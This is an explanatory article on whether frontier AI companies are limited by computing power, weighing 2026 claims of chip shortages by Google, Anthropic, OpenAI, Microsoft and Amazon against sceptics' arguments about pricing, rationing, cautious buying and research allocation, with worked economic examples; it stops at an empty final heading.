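# Is frontier AI limited by computing power? Rationing, rate limits, revenue and the hardware bottleneck

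## What it means for compute to be the binding constraint

Compute means the capacity of the AI chips that a company has running, or the work those chips do. Companies need it both to produce a model and to run it for customers. During 2026, several of the largest developers have said that with more compute they could sell more and build stronger models sooner. Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, wrote in a February post reported by PC Gamer that "the compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated", and guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap almost 38-fold in a year, which suggests that he meant the figure as emphasis.

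AI companies say that demand exceeds what their chips can serve. Sceptics answer that the companies created the shortage themselves through low prices, cautious chip purchases and a decision to give much of their capacity to research. A separate argument is that the supply of chips, power and money cannot keep growing as fast as ever larger models require, so hardware will eventually slow progress, whatever caused today's shortage.

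### Chips, tokens and the cost of a request

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia's GPUs provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network links. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) also counts networking and storage as part of compute capacity, because without them a chip has no data to process.

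Chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would have the same combined peak speed. A rougher measure is the electric power that a company's data centres can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Training is the computation that produces a model. It can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months at a frontier lab, a company or division that trains models at or near the best available. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer requests. Research compute is the capacity a company keeps for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. Models take in and produce text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and companies count and price usage in tokens.

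Most software costs almost nothing to serve once written, but a language model's chips must do a fresh round of calculation for each new token of an answer. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates this work for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Each token takes about two operations for every weight in use, plus further work that grows with the length of the text. At each step, the chips must also move some 500 gigabytes of weights out of memory. Many users can share a step, which makes serving each of them far cheaper. But in Epoch AI's simplified model, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips handling requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out reaches its maximum total output at around 870 simultaneous users, and beyond that each additional user slows the others down.

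In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a rule of thumb that providers need close to a hundred times the compute if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily. The cost of a request also depends on when it is made. At night, a request uses chips that the provider has already paid for and that would otherwise sit idle, so it adds little cost beyond electricity. At a weekday peak, it displaces another customer's request or part of a training run. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

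Companies sell access either per token, so that the bill rises with use, or for a flat monthly fee, often $20. Heim noted that a heavy subscriber can use more compute than $20 buys. Subscriptions therefore carry usage limits, a kind of rate limit, which cap how much a customer may use in a given time. A company may impose such a cap because it has run out of chips, or because the subscriber has become unprofitable even though it has chips to spare.

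Providers have to buy much of their capacity before they know how much customers will want. If they buy too much, the unused chips reduce their margins, and if they buy too little, customers go elsewhere. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company that has bought too little can look for capacity to rent for months, at a higher price than capacity committed for years, but within any one week its supply is nearly fixed.

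### Binding constraints

An input is the binding constraint when more of it would raise output now and more of the other inputs would not. If a data centre has 1,200 chips but only enough power for 1,000, power is the binding constraint. Another 500 chips would add nothing, whereas a larger grid connection would let the 200 idle chips run, after which chips would become the constraint. A calculator on a Stanford course page uses the same idea. In it, the supply of AI compute grows only as fast as the slowest of four inputs: chips, memory, energy and network. Increasing chip production in the calculator moves the bottleneck to energy. Real inputs are less separable than this, since every extra chip also needs power.

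Development economists have a well-worked method for finding the constraint that binds. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, ask when better schooling would speed up a country's growth. Ghana is one of their cautionary cases: schooling there expanded greatly after 1970 while income per head stagnated, so a lack of school places can hardly have been the main thing holding the country back. They look for four signs that an input binds:

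- Its price is high.
- Investment or growth picks up when its supply increases.
- Firms go to some trouble to get round the lack of it.
- Businesses that need little of it do better than businesses that need a lot.

All of these apply to compute. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as its coding assistant Codex reached four million weekly developers, according to Scientific American. OpenAI could have been working around a shortage of chips, though companies drop products for many reasons.

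The price test needs the most care. Santos and Hani warn that the observed price does not reflect real scarcity where banks ration credit or a government subsidises electricity. The analyst then has to estimate a shadow price, which is roughly what one more unit would be worth to whoever got it. Rationing means dividing scarce capacity by limits, queues or refusals rather than by raising the price, so the warning applies directly to AI companies that cap usage.

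### A seller with 100 units

Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity, and customers want 150 at a price of $1 a unit. If each extra cent reduces demand by one unit, customers want exactly 100 at $1.50. That is the market-clearing price, at which demand equals capacity.

| | Ration at $1 | Charge $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Units customers want | 150 | 100 |
| Units sold | 100 | 100 |
| Units of demand turned away | 50 | 0 |
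| Revenue | $100 | $150 |
| Extra revenue from one more unit | $1.00 | $0.49 |

To sell 101 units instead of 100, the company must lower its price from $1.50 to $1.49. The new buyer adds $1.49, but the other hundred units each sell for a cent less, so revenue rises by only 49 cents, from $150 to $150.49. A company that could charge the new buyer separately would keep nearly the whole $1.50. So would a small seller in a competitive market, because its extra unit would not move the price.

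A company that rations can therefore say truthfully that it would sell 50 more units if it had them, each for a full dollar. But buying them may not be its most profitable option. If each unit of capacity costs 60 cents, rationing 100 units at $1 leaves a profit of $40, expanding to 150 units at the same price leaves $60, and raising the price to $1.50 without expanding leaves $90. Adding a 101st unit would then reduce profit by 11 cents. Every chip is busy in all of these cases, so full data centres alone don't show whether more compute would be profitable.

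The example leaves out long-term effects. Customers who refuse to pay $1.50 may go to a competitor and stay there, and a young company may value them at far more than this month's revenue. Heim thinks AI companies currently prefer to limit usage so that everybody can try the product, though he expects prices to rise eventually.

Rationing also hides how much customers value the capacity. With the demand assumed here, some buyers would pay as much as $2.50 a unit. If the company allotted its 100 units by lottery at the posted price of $1, customers who missed out would value the units they didn't get at $1.75 each on average.

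*The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns managers that the usual definition of a shadow price, the most a firm should pay for another unit of a resource, is misleading when the calculation has already subtracted some of the costs. Suppose the rationing company deducts 20 cents of electricity from every $1 sale. One more unit of capacity is then worth 80 cents, and the company can pay up to that much for the chip in addition to the electricity. A manager who compares the 80 cents with the combined cost of the chip and electricity counts the electricity twice.

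### Scarcity, shortage and high cost

Compute is always scarce, because people could use more of it than exists. Economic Futures' *Scarcity vs Shortages* treats scarcity as permanent and universal, and a shortage as specific to a particular market at a particular price. It gives the example of Taylor Swift tickets, where the seller could end the shortage by adding seats or charging more.

Macmillan's textbook passage *Why Does the Market Price Rise* gives an example of a shortage in the natural gas market. At a price of $2.75, below the equilibrium of $3, buyers want 11.5 trillion BTUs and sellers offer 9.1 trillion, a shortage of 2.4 trillion. A higher price closes the gap by reducing the amount buyers want and increasing the amount sellers offer. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can't increase supply in the short run, so the whole adjustment falls on its customers.

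When the price rises enough to bring demand down to supply, the shortage ends but the high cost remains. At $1.50 the imaginary company has no shortage, yet it has no more chips than before, and the customers who wanted another 50 units at $1 go without. The same distinction applies to AI companies as buyers. A lab that can rent chips at twice the usual rate has a cost problem, which money can solve, whereas a lab that offers the going rate and finds nobody with chips to rent faces a shortage.

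### Three claims under one name

People who call AI "compute-constrained" may mean that a company cannot serve all its customers, that it cannot run all the research it wants, or that the world cannot build chips and data centres fast enough to continue scaling (giving each new generation of models more compute). Each claim can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

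The best evidence of unserved customers would be buyers who are willing to pay the posted price per token but still face queues or refusals, followed by a jump in sales when new capacity opens at the same price. Caps on flat-rate subscriptions are weaker evidence, because they may only protect the seller's margin. Revenue figures can also mislead, because companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $1 billion in a month would have a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $6 billion over the past twelve months.

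Several frontier labs told Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, that they feared they had spent too little on compute, either because they had not foreseen the surge in demand or because they had failed to secure power, chips or data-centre leases. Only the second reason describes a limit on supply, since a company that misjudged demand might have been able to get the chips easily a year earlier.

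Whether compute limits research is harder to judge from outside, because there are no waiting customers or prices to observe. Researchers can nearly always think of another experiment, so a long list of unrun experiments shows that compute is scarce but is weak evidence that it is the binding constraint. Better evidence would be a company that gets results faster when it adds chips but not when it hires more people, or one that gives up paying customers to free capacity for experiments. Heim cited recent reports that something like 60% of the companies' compute went to research and development. If that is right, a lab that turns customers away usually owns chips that could serve them but has chosen to use those chips for something else.

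The claim about the world's capacity to build needs evidence from suppliers: order books, delivery times, and prices that rise even for old equipment. Some of this evidence exists. The Economist reported that the rent of an H100 rose by about 30% in the months after November 2025, as customers who could not get newer chips turned to older ones. In September 2026, *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had indicated its production could fall roughly $100 billion short of customers' needs in the following year. Nvidia benefits from an impression of scarcity, and its figure describes a shortage at its own prices. The company had also just reported that quarterly revenue was up 106% from a year earlier. Supply can fall well short of orders and still grow very fast, so the claim about scaling depends on whether factories and power companies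 can increase supply as fast as larger models require.

A lab's compute can also grow faster than the world's total if the lab outbids other users for chips, as the leading labs have been doing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half, so they can still outbid others for more. But a group that already holds half of the world's compute can double its share only once, and after that its compute can grow no faster than the total.

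## The AI companies' case: more demand than they can serve

A lab can run short of chips even if it outbids everyone else for them, and several of the largest AI companies say this happened to them in 2026. They say customers are ready to buy at today's prices and new chips are fully used almost as soon as they start running, so sales can grow only as fast as capacity.

OpenAI's finance chief made the broadest version of this claim in January. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) called compute "the scarcest resource in AI". She wrote that more compute "would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization" over three years in which OpenAI's compute and revenue had grown at about the same pace. Nobody can check this against the company's accounts, because it concerns sales that never happened.

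Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said much the same about Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to Google's Gemini models. "We are compute-constrained in the near term," he told investors in April, as quoted by Nusca (2026) in *Google*, a Fortune newsletter. He added that cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet that demand". Google Cloud took in $20 billion that quarter, and its backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled, nearly doubled in three months, according to Sultan (2026) in *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports*. Pichai blamed part of the increase on the lack of computing power, but cloud contracts often run for years, so much of a backlog can be for services that customers don't want yet.

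In the spring, Anthropic said in a statement to Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The company also called compute "a constraint across the entire industry".

### What they said in the autumn

Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to AI labs and other businesses, still reported excess demand at the end of October. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts on 28 October, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% to $33.17 billion. That beat analysts' forecast of $32.32 billion even though some outside providers delivered capacity late, according to Wheatley (2026)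 in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*.

A day later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than 6,000 a day. "Customers are gobbling it up," he said on the call, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Sales at Amazon's cloud unit rose 39.3%, the fastest growth in nearly five years.

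These growth rates are equally compatible with a shortage of chips and with a supply that just meets demand. In a shortage, a company sells new capacity as soon as it is installed, so its sales grow only as fast as it can add chips. Only the executives' statements about unmet demand distinguish the two cases, and neither Hood nor Jassy said how large that demand was.

Google Cloud's revenue reached $30.71 billion in the third quarter, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue was about 50% higher than in the quarter when Pichai called the business compute-constrained. Google may still have been turning customers away, but the constraint had not stopped it from growing very quickly.

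The labs themselves had become quieter on the subject. In August, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) was mainly about getting more out of each chip. Friar presented test results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first self-designed inference chip, and argued that having many suppliers helps the company to "maintain pricing discipline". She did not repeat the claim that compute was holding back sales. The essay accompanied those test results, so the change of subject may reflect the occasion more than any easing of supply.

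Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% over the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to competition, saying that users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. There were also claims of a seasonal dip in usage. If competition was the main cause, then by the summer demand was limiting Anthropic's sales more than compute was, and the company's case for a compute shortage is much stronger for the spring than for the summer.

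### Turning away a paying customer

A company can say it is short of chips without losing a sale, whether or not the statement is true. But a company with idle chips has good reason not to refuse an order, because it would lose almost the whole price of the sale. A company whose chips are all busy would lose little or nothing by refusing, because the order would only have displaced another.

In the best-known case, which the Financial Times reported on 28 June 2026, Google told Meta around March that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, according to Sultan's summary of the report, and other Google customers also got less than they wanted, though they were less affected. The limits were still in place when the report came out.

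*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had been using Gemini to automate safety work, such as removing harmful posts and scams. Meta has been moving such work to its own model, Muse Spark. Google therefore risked losing more than a few months of sales, because a customer that has built its own replacement may not come back. Google had also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, which suggests that it had no idle chips of its own.

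Google had a reason to serve Meta last, because the two compete in advertising and AI, but that doesn't explain why it would also limit other customers or why Pichai would tell investors that the shortage was costing Google revenue. Meta's instruction telling staff to use fewer tokens is weaker evidence of a shortage, because the company was trying to cut its AI costs anyway. The whole account also depends on unnamed sources. Google and Meta declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

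Even a fully confirmed refusal would show a shortage only at the price Google was asking. Google could have quoted Meta a higher price and let Meta decide how much it still wanted. But the refusal would show that a large company with money to spend asked for more computing power and didn't get it, which neither a busy data centre nor a long backlog can show.

OpenAI closed its video generator Sora "in part to free up precious compute", according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. A product that earns little can still be worth running on chips that would otherwise sit idle, so the closure, like a refused order, suggests that OpenAI had a better use for them.

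But "in part" means OpenAI may have had other reasons, and Tech Brew didn't report how many chips Sora used or how much money it brought in. If Sora was losing money on every video, OpenAI could have closed it even if it had chips to spare. Any company with a limited budget also regularly moves chips to more valuable uses. The Meta case is stronger evidence of unmet demand because Google could not fill a buyer's order.

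Some restrictions don't clearly show a shortage of computing power. In April Anthropic offered Mythos, then its newest and largest model, only to a select group of large firms. Rivals and users suspected a lack of chips, but Anthropic's stated reason was the security risk from the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Nolan noted. An outsider can't tell from the restriction alone which reason mattered more. The limits on Claude subscriptions are similarly ambiguous, since they can protect profits as well as capacity.

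Long-term purchases are also evidence that AI companies expect strong demand. Herrera reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, even if it doesn't use that capacity. A company that secretly expected weak demand would be foolish to sign such a contract. But the contract is evidence of what Anthropic expects over seven years, and only weak evidence of whether it had customers waiting when it signed.

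### How a forecast turns into a shortage

Companies can run short of compute without having been careless. According to Friar, securing compute takes commitments "made years in advance". She wrote that capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

Small errors in a growth forecast become large ones over that time. Suppose a company expects demand to double each year and orders capacity two years ahead, enough for four times today's demand. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year instead, it reaches 6.25 times today's level, and the company can serve only 64% of it. If demand grows 1.5-fold a year, it reaches 2.25 times today's level, and 44% of the chips sit idle.

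Anthropic's forecast for 2026 was wrong by much more than that. Dario Amodei told the company's developer conference in May that it had planned to grow about tenfold during the year, but was growing at a rate that could make it 80 times as big. "I hope that 80-times growth doesn't continue because that's just crazy," he said, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's shortage of compute.

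The 80-fold figure extends one quarter's growth to a full year. A business that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic's published figures fit this. Its run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion late in 2025 to $30 billion in April, Tech Brew reported. If that took a hundred days, the same pace for a full year would multiply revenue about 81-fold. Annualising also magnifies small differences. Quarterly growth of 2.5-fold becomes 39-fold over a year, and 3.5-fold becomes 150-fold.

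The pace did not last. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. By the same method, revenue grew at an annual rate of about 37-fold between the first and second quarters and a little over fourfold between the second and third.

The tenfold plan may turn out to be roughly right for the whole year. The table is based on the assumptions that the plan referred to run-rate revenue and that Anthropic expected to grow by the same percentage each month. The figures reached in May and August are the revenue of the quarter around each month, multiplied by four.

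| | Steady path to tenfold growth | What Anthropic reached |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | $17 billion | $30 billion |
| Mid-May 2026 | $21 billion | $46 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | $38 billion | $67 billion |
| End of 2026 | $90 billion | |

On these assumptions, from the spring onwards Anthropic was selling about twice as much as it had planned. One more quarter of 45% growth would take the run rate to about $97 billion, slightly more than ten times its starting level. So a company can be badly short of chips in April even if its forecast for December is nearly right.

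At the same conference, Anthropic announced that it would make up some of the shortfall by renting all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It could do so quickly because SpaceX had reportedly been getting little useful work out of the chips. Parekh cited a utilisation of 11%, compared with 40% or more at other companies that train large models. Utilisation here means the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful calculation, and even a well-run data centre stays far below 100%. Anthropic said the deal would let some subscribers do more coding before they reached a limit.

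The spring shortage is hard to describe as a simple lack of chips, because some of the chips Anthropic needed already existed and were running far below their potential in a competitor's building. But a company can't count on a competitor having that much spare capacity, and building new data centers takes far longer than leasing existing capacity. One infrastructure executive told The Wall Street Journal that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for", according to Tech Brew.

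Capacity can also arrive late even when a company has ordered the right amount. Hood said late deliveries from outside providers were one reason Microsoft's capital spending was below analysts' predictions. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, when it would receive power, and what would happen if the projects ran late. The analyst said a lab facing such delays has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere.

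A careful buyer will run short fairly often even with an unbiased forecast. The company in the earlier example sells a unit of capacity for $1 and pays 60 cents for it in advance. One more unit brings in $1 if demand is high enough to use it and nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it is above 60%. The company will therefore stop buying when its chance of running short has fallen to 60%. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

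The calculation leaves out two risks: customers lost in a shortage may never return, and a company that buys far too much computing power may go bankrupt. Tech Brew paraphrased Amodei as saying it was better to lose customers in the short term than to bankrupt the company by overestimating demand. Frequent outages were pushing some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors.

In an internal memo that CNBC obtained, OpenAI's revenue chief wrote that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by failing to secure enough compute and was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve" than its competitors. This claim comes from a rival, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's description of an industry-wide constraint. If OpenAI bought more compute at the same time, at least part of Anthropic's shortage came from its own earlier decisions.

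### What the speakers stand to gain

All of these companies benefit if investors believe them. If chips are in short supply, investors can expect the companies to find customers for any chips they add. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, while its capital spending was 121% of its cash from operations (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its quarterly filing also included $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

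On the day Jassy spoke of customers gobbling up chips, Amazon reported that over twelve months it had spent $42.4 billion more than its business brought in. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading. Jassy needed to justify spending $220 billion in one year, and customers waiting for capacity are a strong reason to spend it. Companies that rent out capacity have another motive to talk about a shortage, because customers who expect one are likely to sign up sooner and for longer.

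Admitting to a shortage can also hurt an AI company. Customers may worry that service will be unreliable, and rivals can use the admission against the company, as the OpenAI memo showed. In April, when users complained that the coding tool Claude Code had become worse, many suspected Anthropic of degrading it to save compute. Anthropic published an account of three engineering mistakes and maintained that it never degrades its models on purpose, as Nolan reported. The suspicion was damaging enough that Anthropic preferred admitting mistakes to blaming the shortage.

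Defenders of the companies' statements also point to the law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, falls under the US Securities Act of 1933. Once such a registration takes effect, buyers of the shares can sue if it misstates or omits an important fact, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the filing's accuracy. Executives' statements on earnings calls fall under anti-fraud rules, which generally require proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

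This gives the October statements more weight than a company blog post or a remark to a journalist, though how much more depends on the kind of statement. Anthropic warned investors that its success depends on access to compute, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But companies list such risks partly to protect themselves, because shareholders are far more likely to sue over an omitted risk than an exaggerated one. The warning shows that compute could limit Anthropic's sales, but not whether it was already doing so when the company filed.

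Forecasts also carry less legal risk for the speaker. Jassy expects cloud sales to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years, and US law largely protects listed companies from lawsuits over such predictions if they come with suitable warnings. The protection does not cover initial public offerings such as Anthropic's, or statements about present facts. Pichai's claim that revenue "would have been higher" is hard to disprove because it describes a hypothetical quarter. Hood's claim that demand exceeded supply is easier to test. Microsoft presumably knows which orders it delayed or declined, and a shareholder whose lawsuit survived the early stages could demand the records.

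## The sceptics' case: shortages that come from pricing, buying and allocation

A statement like Hood's can be true without explaining why the company ran short. Sceptics blame how the companies charge, how much capacity they ordered and how much of it they keep for research.

### A price of zero for the next request

A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays nothing extra for one more request. The seller with 100 units has customers who want 150 units at $1 each and 100 at $1.50. If the same pattern continues, they want 250 when extra units are free. With a flat fee, the seller would therefore still be 50 units short after doubling its capacity to 200, and would still need usage limits. If it charged $1 a unit instead, 50 of those 200 units would be idle.

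Adding those last 50 units would also be wasteful, because customers value each of them at less than 50 cents and a unit of capacity costs 60 cents. So a company that charges a flat fee should keep some limits even if it can get all the chips it wants. Software agents make limits more pressing, because a coding agent can work through the night at no extra charge to the subscriber. Anthropic blocked some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using its flat-rate plans.

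A flat fee also gives people no reason to pick a cheaper model. Heim told Scientific American that many users' habits are "like asking Albert Einstein how to open a bottle of wine". The companies have started to choose for users. ChatGPT's automatic mode picks a model for each question, and Anthropic began giving users its smaller Sonnet model by default.

Customers who pay per token can have the opposite problem. According to a transcript, Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said customers had often tried to make do with Sonnet on problems that called for Opus, a larger and more expensive model. He was speaking in Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview released on 13 May.

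Heim observed that rate limits appear mostly on monthly subscriptions. This fits both the sceptics' explanation and a real chip shortage. A company short of chips would limit subscribers first, because their extra requests bring in no extra money.

Defenders of the companies reply that limits and outages also affected customers who pay per token, which flat-fee pricing can't explain. The public evidence for this is fairly thin. Axios reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping pace with demand and that paying customers faced limits and outages, but it did not separate subscribers from per-token customers. Google's refusal to sell Meta all the Gemini capacity it wanted is a better example, because Meta was trying to buy more rather than using up an allowance. The outages that drove some of Anthropic's business clients to competitors are harder to interpret, because a software fault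 can cause an outage even when a service has plenty of chips.

Sceptics can also answer that companies choose their price per token, just as they would choose a flat fee. The podcast's host asked Rao why companies short of compute don't raise their prices a lot. Rao replied that Anthropic wanted to get its models into as many businesses as possible and had made very few price changes. The biggest was a cut in the price of Opus when it launched Opus 4.5. Efficiency gains had made the model cheaper to run, and usage then rose by far more than expected. Rao called this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total after it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use.

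This is a good reason to cut prices when a company has spare chips, but not to keep them low when every chip is busy. Suppose a company halves its price and customers want three times as many tokens. If it can serve them all, its revenue rises by 50%. If its chips were already all busy, it sells the same number of tokens and its revenue halves. A company with no spare chips could instead raise its price to the market-clearing level without losing sales in the short run.

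Rao's other reason, that customers value stable prices, is more convincing. Businesses could swap Opus 4.6 into products they had built on Opus 4.5 without recalculating their costs. A temporary price rise could also drive some of them away for good. If so, Anthropic rations now to protect later sales. The sceptics are right that Anthropic chooses to ration rather than raise prices, but it would not have to choose if it had enough chips to serve everyone at the price it wants to keep.

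### How much capacity a careful buyer orders

The newsvendor problem gives a rule for how often a careful buyer should run short. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1 and earns $2 when a customer uses it. One more unit then gains the company $1 if demand is high enough and loses it $1 if not, so the company should stop buying when its chance of meeting all demand is

(2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5

In general, if a unit costs *c* and earns *p* when used, the best order size meets all demand with probability (*p* − *c*) / *p*. The company in this example will run short half the time.

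An AI lab can do better than a newspaper seller because it can use spare chips for experiments. If an idle unit is worth $0.50 to research, the lab loses $0.50 on each unit no customer wants, half as much as before, so it should buy more. With *v* for the value of an idle unit, the probability becomes (*p* − *c*) / (*p* − *v*), which here is 1 / 1.5, or about two thirds.

The size of the order also depends on the forecast. In the table, demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units.

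| | Idle capacity is worthless | Idle capacity is worth $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 100 units | 117 units |
| Chance of meeting all demand | 50% | 67% |
| Average unmet demand | 12.5 units | 5.6 units |
| Average idle capacity | 12.5 units | 22.2 units |
| Average profit | $75 | $83 |

The company could avoid shortages by buying 150 units, but its average profit would fall to $50 if idle capacity is worthless, or to $75 if research can use it. Greater uncertainty makes the shortages larger. If demand could be anywhere from zero to 200 units and idle capacity is worthless, the best order is still 100 units and the company still runs short half the time, but average unmet demand doubles to 25 units.

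Rao described Anthropic's purchases in similar terms. "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business," he said, while a company that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the best models. Anthropic forecasts demand, considers a range of scenarios one to two years ahead, and works backwards to decide how much to buy. Rao called this range the "cone of uncertainty".

Rao said Anthropic wants to be towards the top end of the range. He also said the company sometimes gets its demand forecasts wrong and writes flexibility into its contracts to limit the damage. He spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute.

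How often a well-run lab should be short of computing power depends heavily on how much revenue its chips earn. Epoch AI estimated that from August to December 2025 OpenAI took in $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on inference compute, or $1.50 of revenue for each dollar of inference. If idle chips were worthless, a company with that return should meet all demand only a third of the time.

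Anthropic appears to earn much more. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and a compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third of that expense went to serving customers. On that estimate, Anthropic took in more than $5 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. By the same rule, a company with that return should have enough capacity about four times out of five.

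These are averages, but the rule depends on the revenue from the next unit, which may be much lower. OpenAI's inference bill also covers free users, so a paying customer's request probably earns more than $1.50 per dollar of compute. Still, the gap between the two companies is wide enough to matter, because with returns like Anthropic's, a shortage is harder to explain as the normal result of a sensible order.

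But Anthropic ordered much of its 2026 capacity when its finances looked far worse. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists its reported 2025 revenue as $4.5 billion and its spending on cloud compute as $6.8 billion. Given those figures, Anthropic could not count on $5 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving capacity.

The newsvendor rule maximises average profit, which suits a seller who can recover from a bad day but not one who could go bankrupt. Dario Amodei described this risk in February, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was on course for about $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion, and a data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and earned $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

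The $200 billion gap in that example is larger than the $131 billion that, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had on hand by October 2026. A forecast that is 25% too high could destroy the company, whereas with one that is 25% too low it would lose some sales and customers. A lab in that position has reason to order less than the newsvendor rule recommends, which would make it run short more often.

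A lab can also order cautiously and plan to rent short-term compute if demand turns out high. Suppose a unit costs $1 when ordered early and $1.50 when rented late. Each unit the lab is short then costs it an extra 50 cents, while each unused early unit wastes $1. The best early order would therefore cover all demand only a third of the time, and the lab would rent the shortfall the rest of the time. But renting late can reduce margins. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter, when its growth slowed, and that the company blamed the fall mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

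This plan fails if no chips are available to rent, and the companies have a good reply to the sceptics here, because their suppliers are cautious buyers too. Heim said that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built factories without customers and could not keep them about 80% busy. A lab that wants to increase its order may therefore find that the factories needed to fill it don't exist.

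Cautious buying also doesn't explain well why many labs would run short at once. If two labs each run short half the time and their forecasting errors are unrelated, both will be short only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, at least one has room for the other's customers. An industry-wide shortage suggests a cause the labs share, such as a jump in demand that none of them foresaw or a limit on what they could buy.

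The events of spring 2026 partly fit both explanations. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its limits, according to Axios, which suggests that at least one competitor had done a better job of buying compute. But one lab's large orders can also contribute to another's shortage. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was locking up the best supply.

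### Chips that could serve customers

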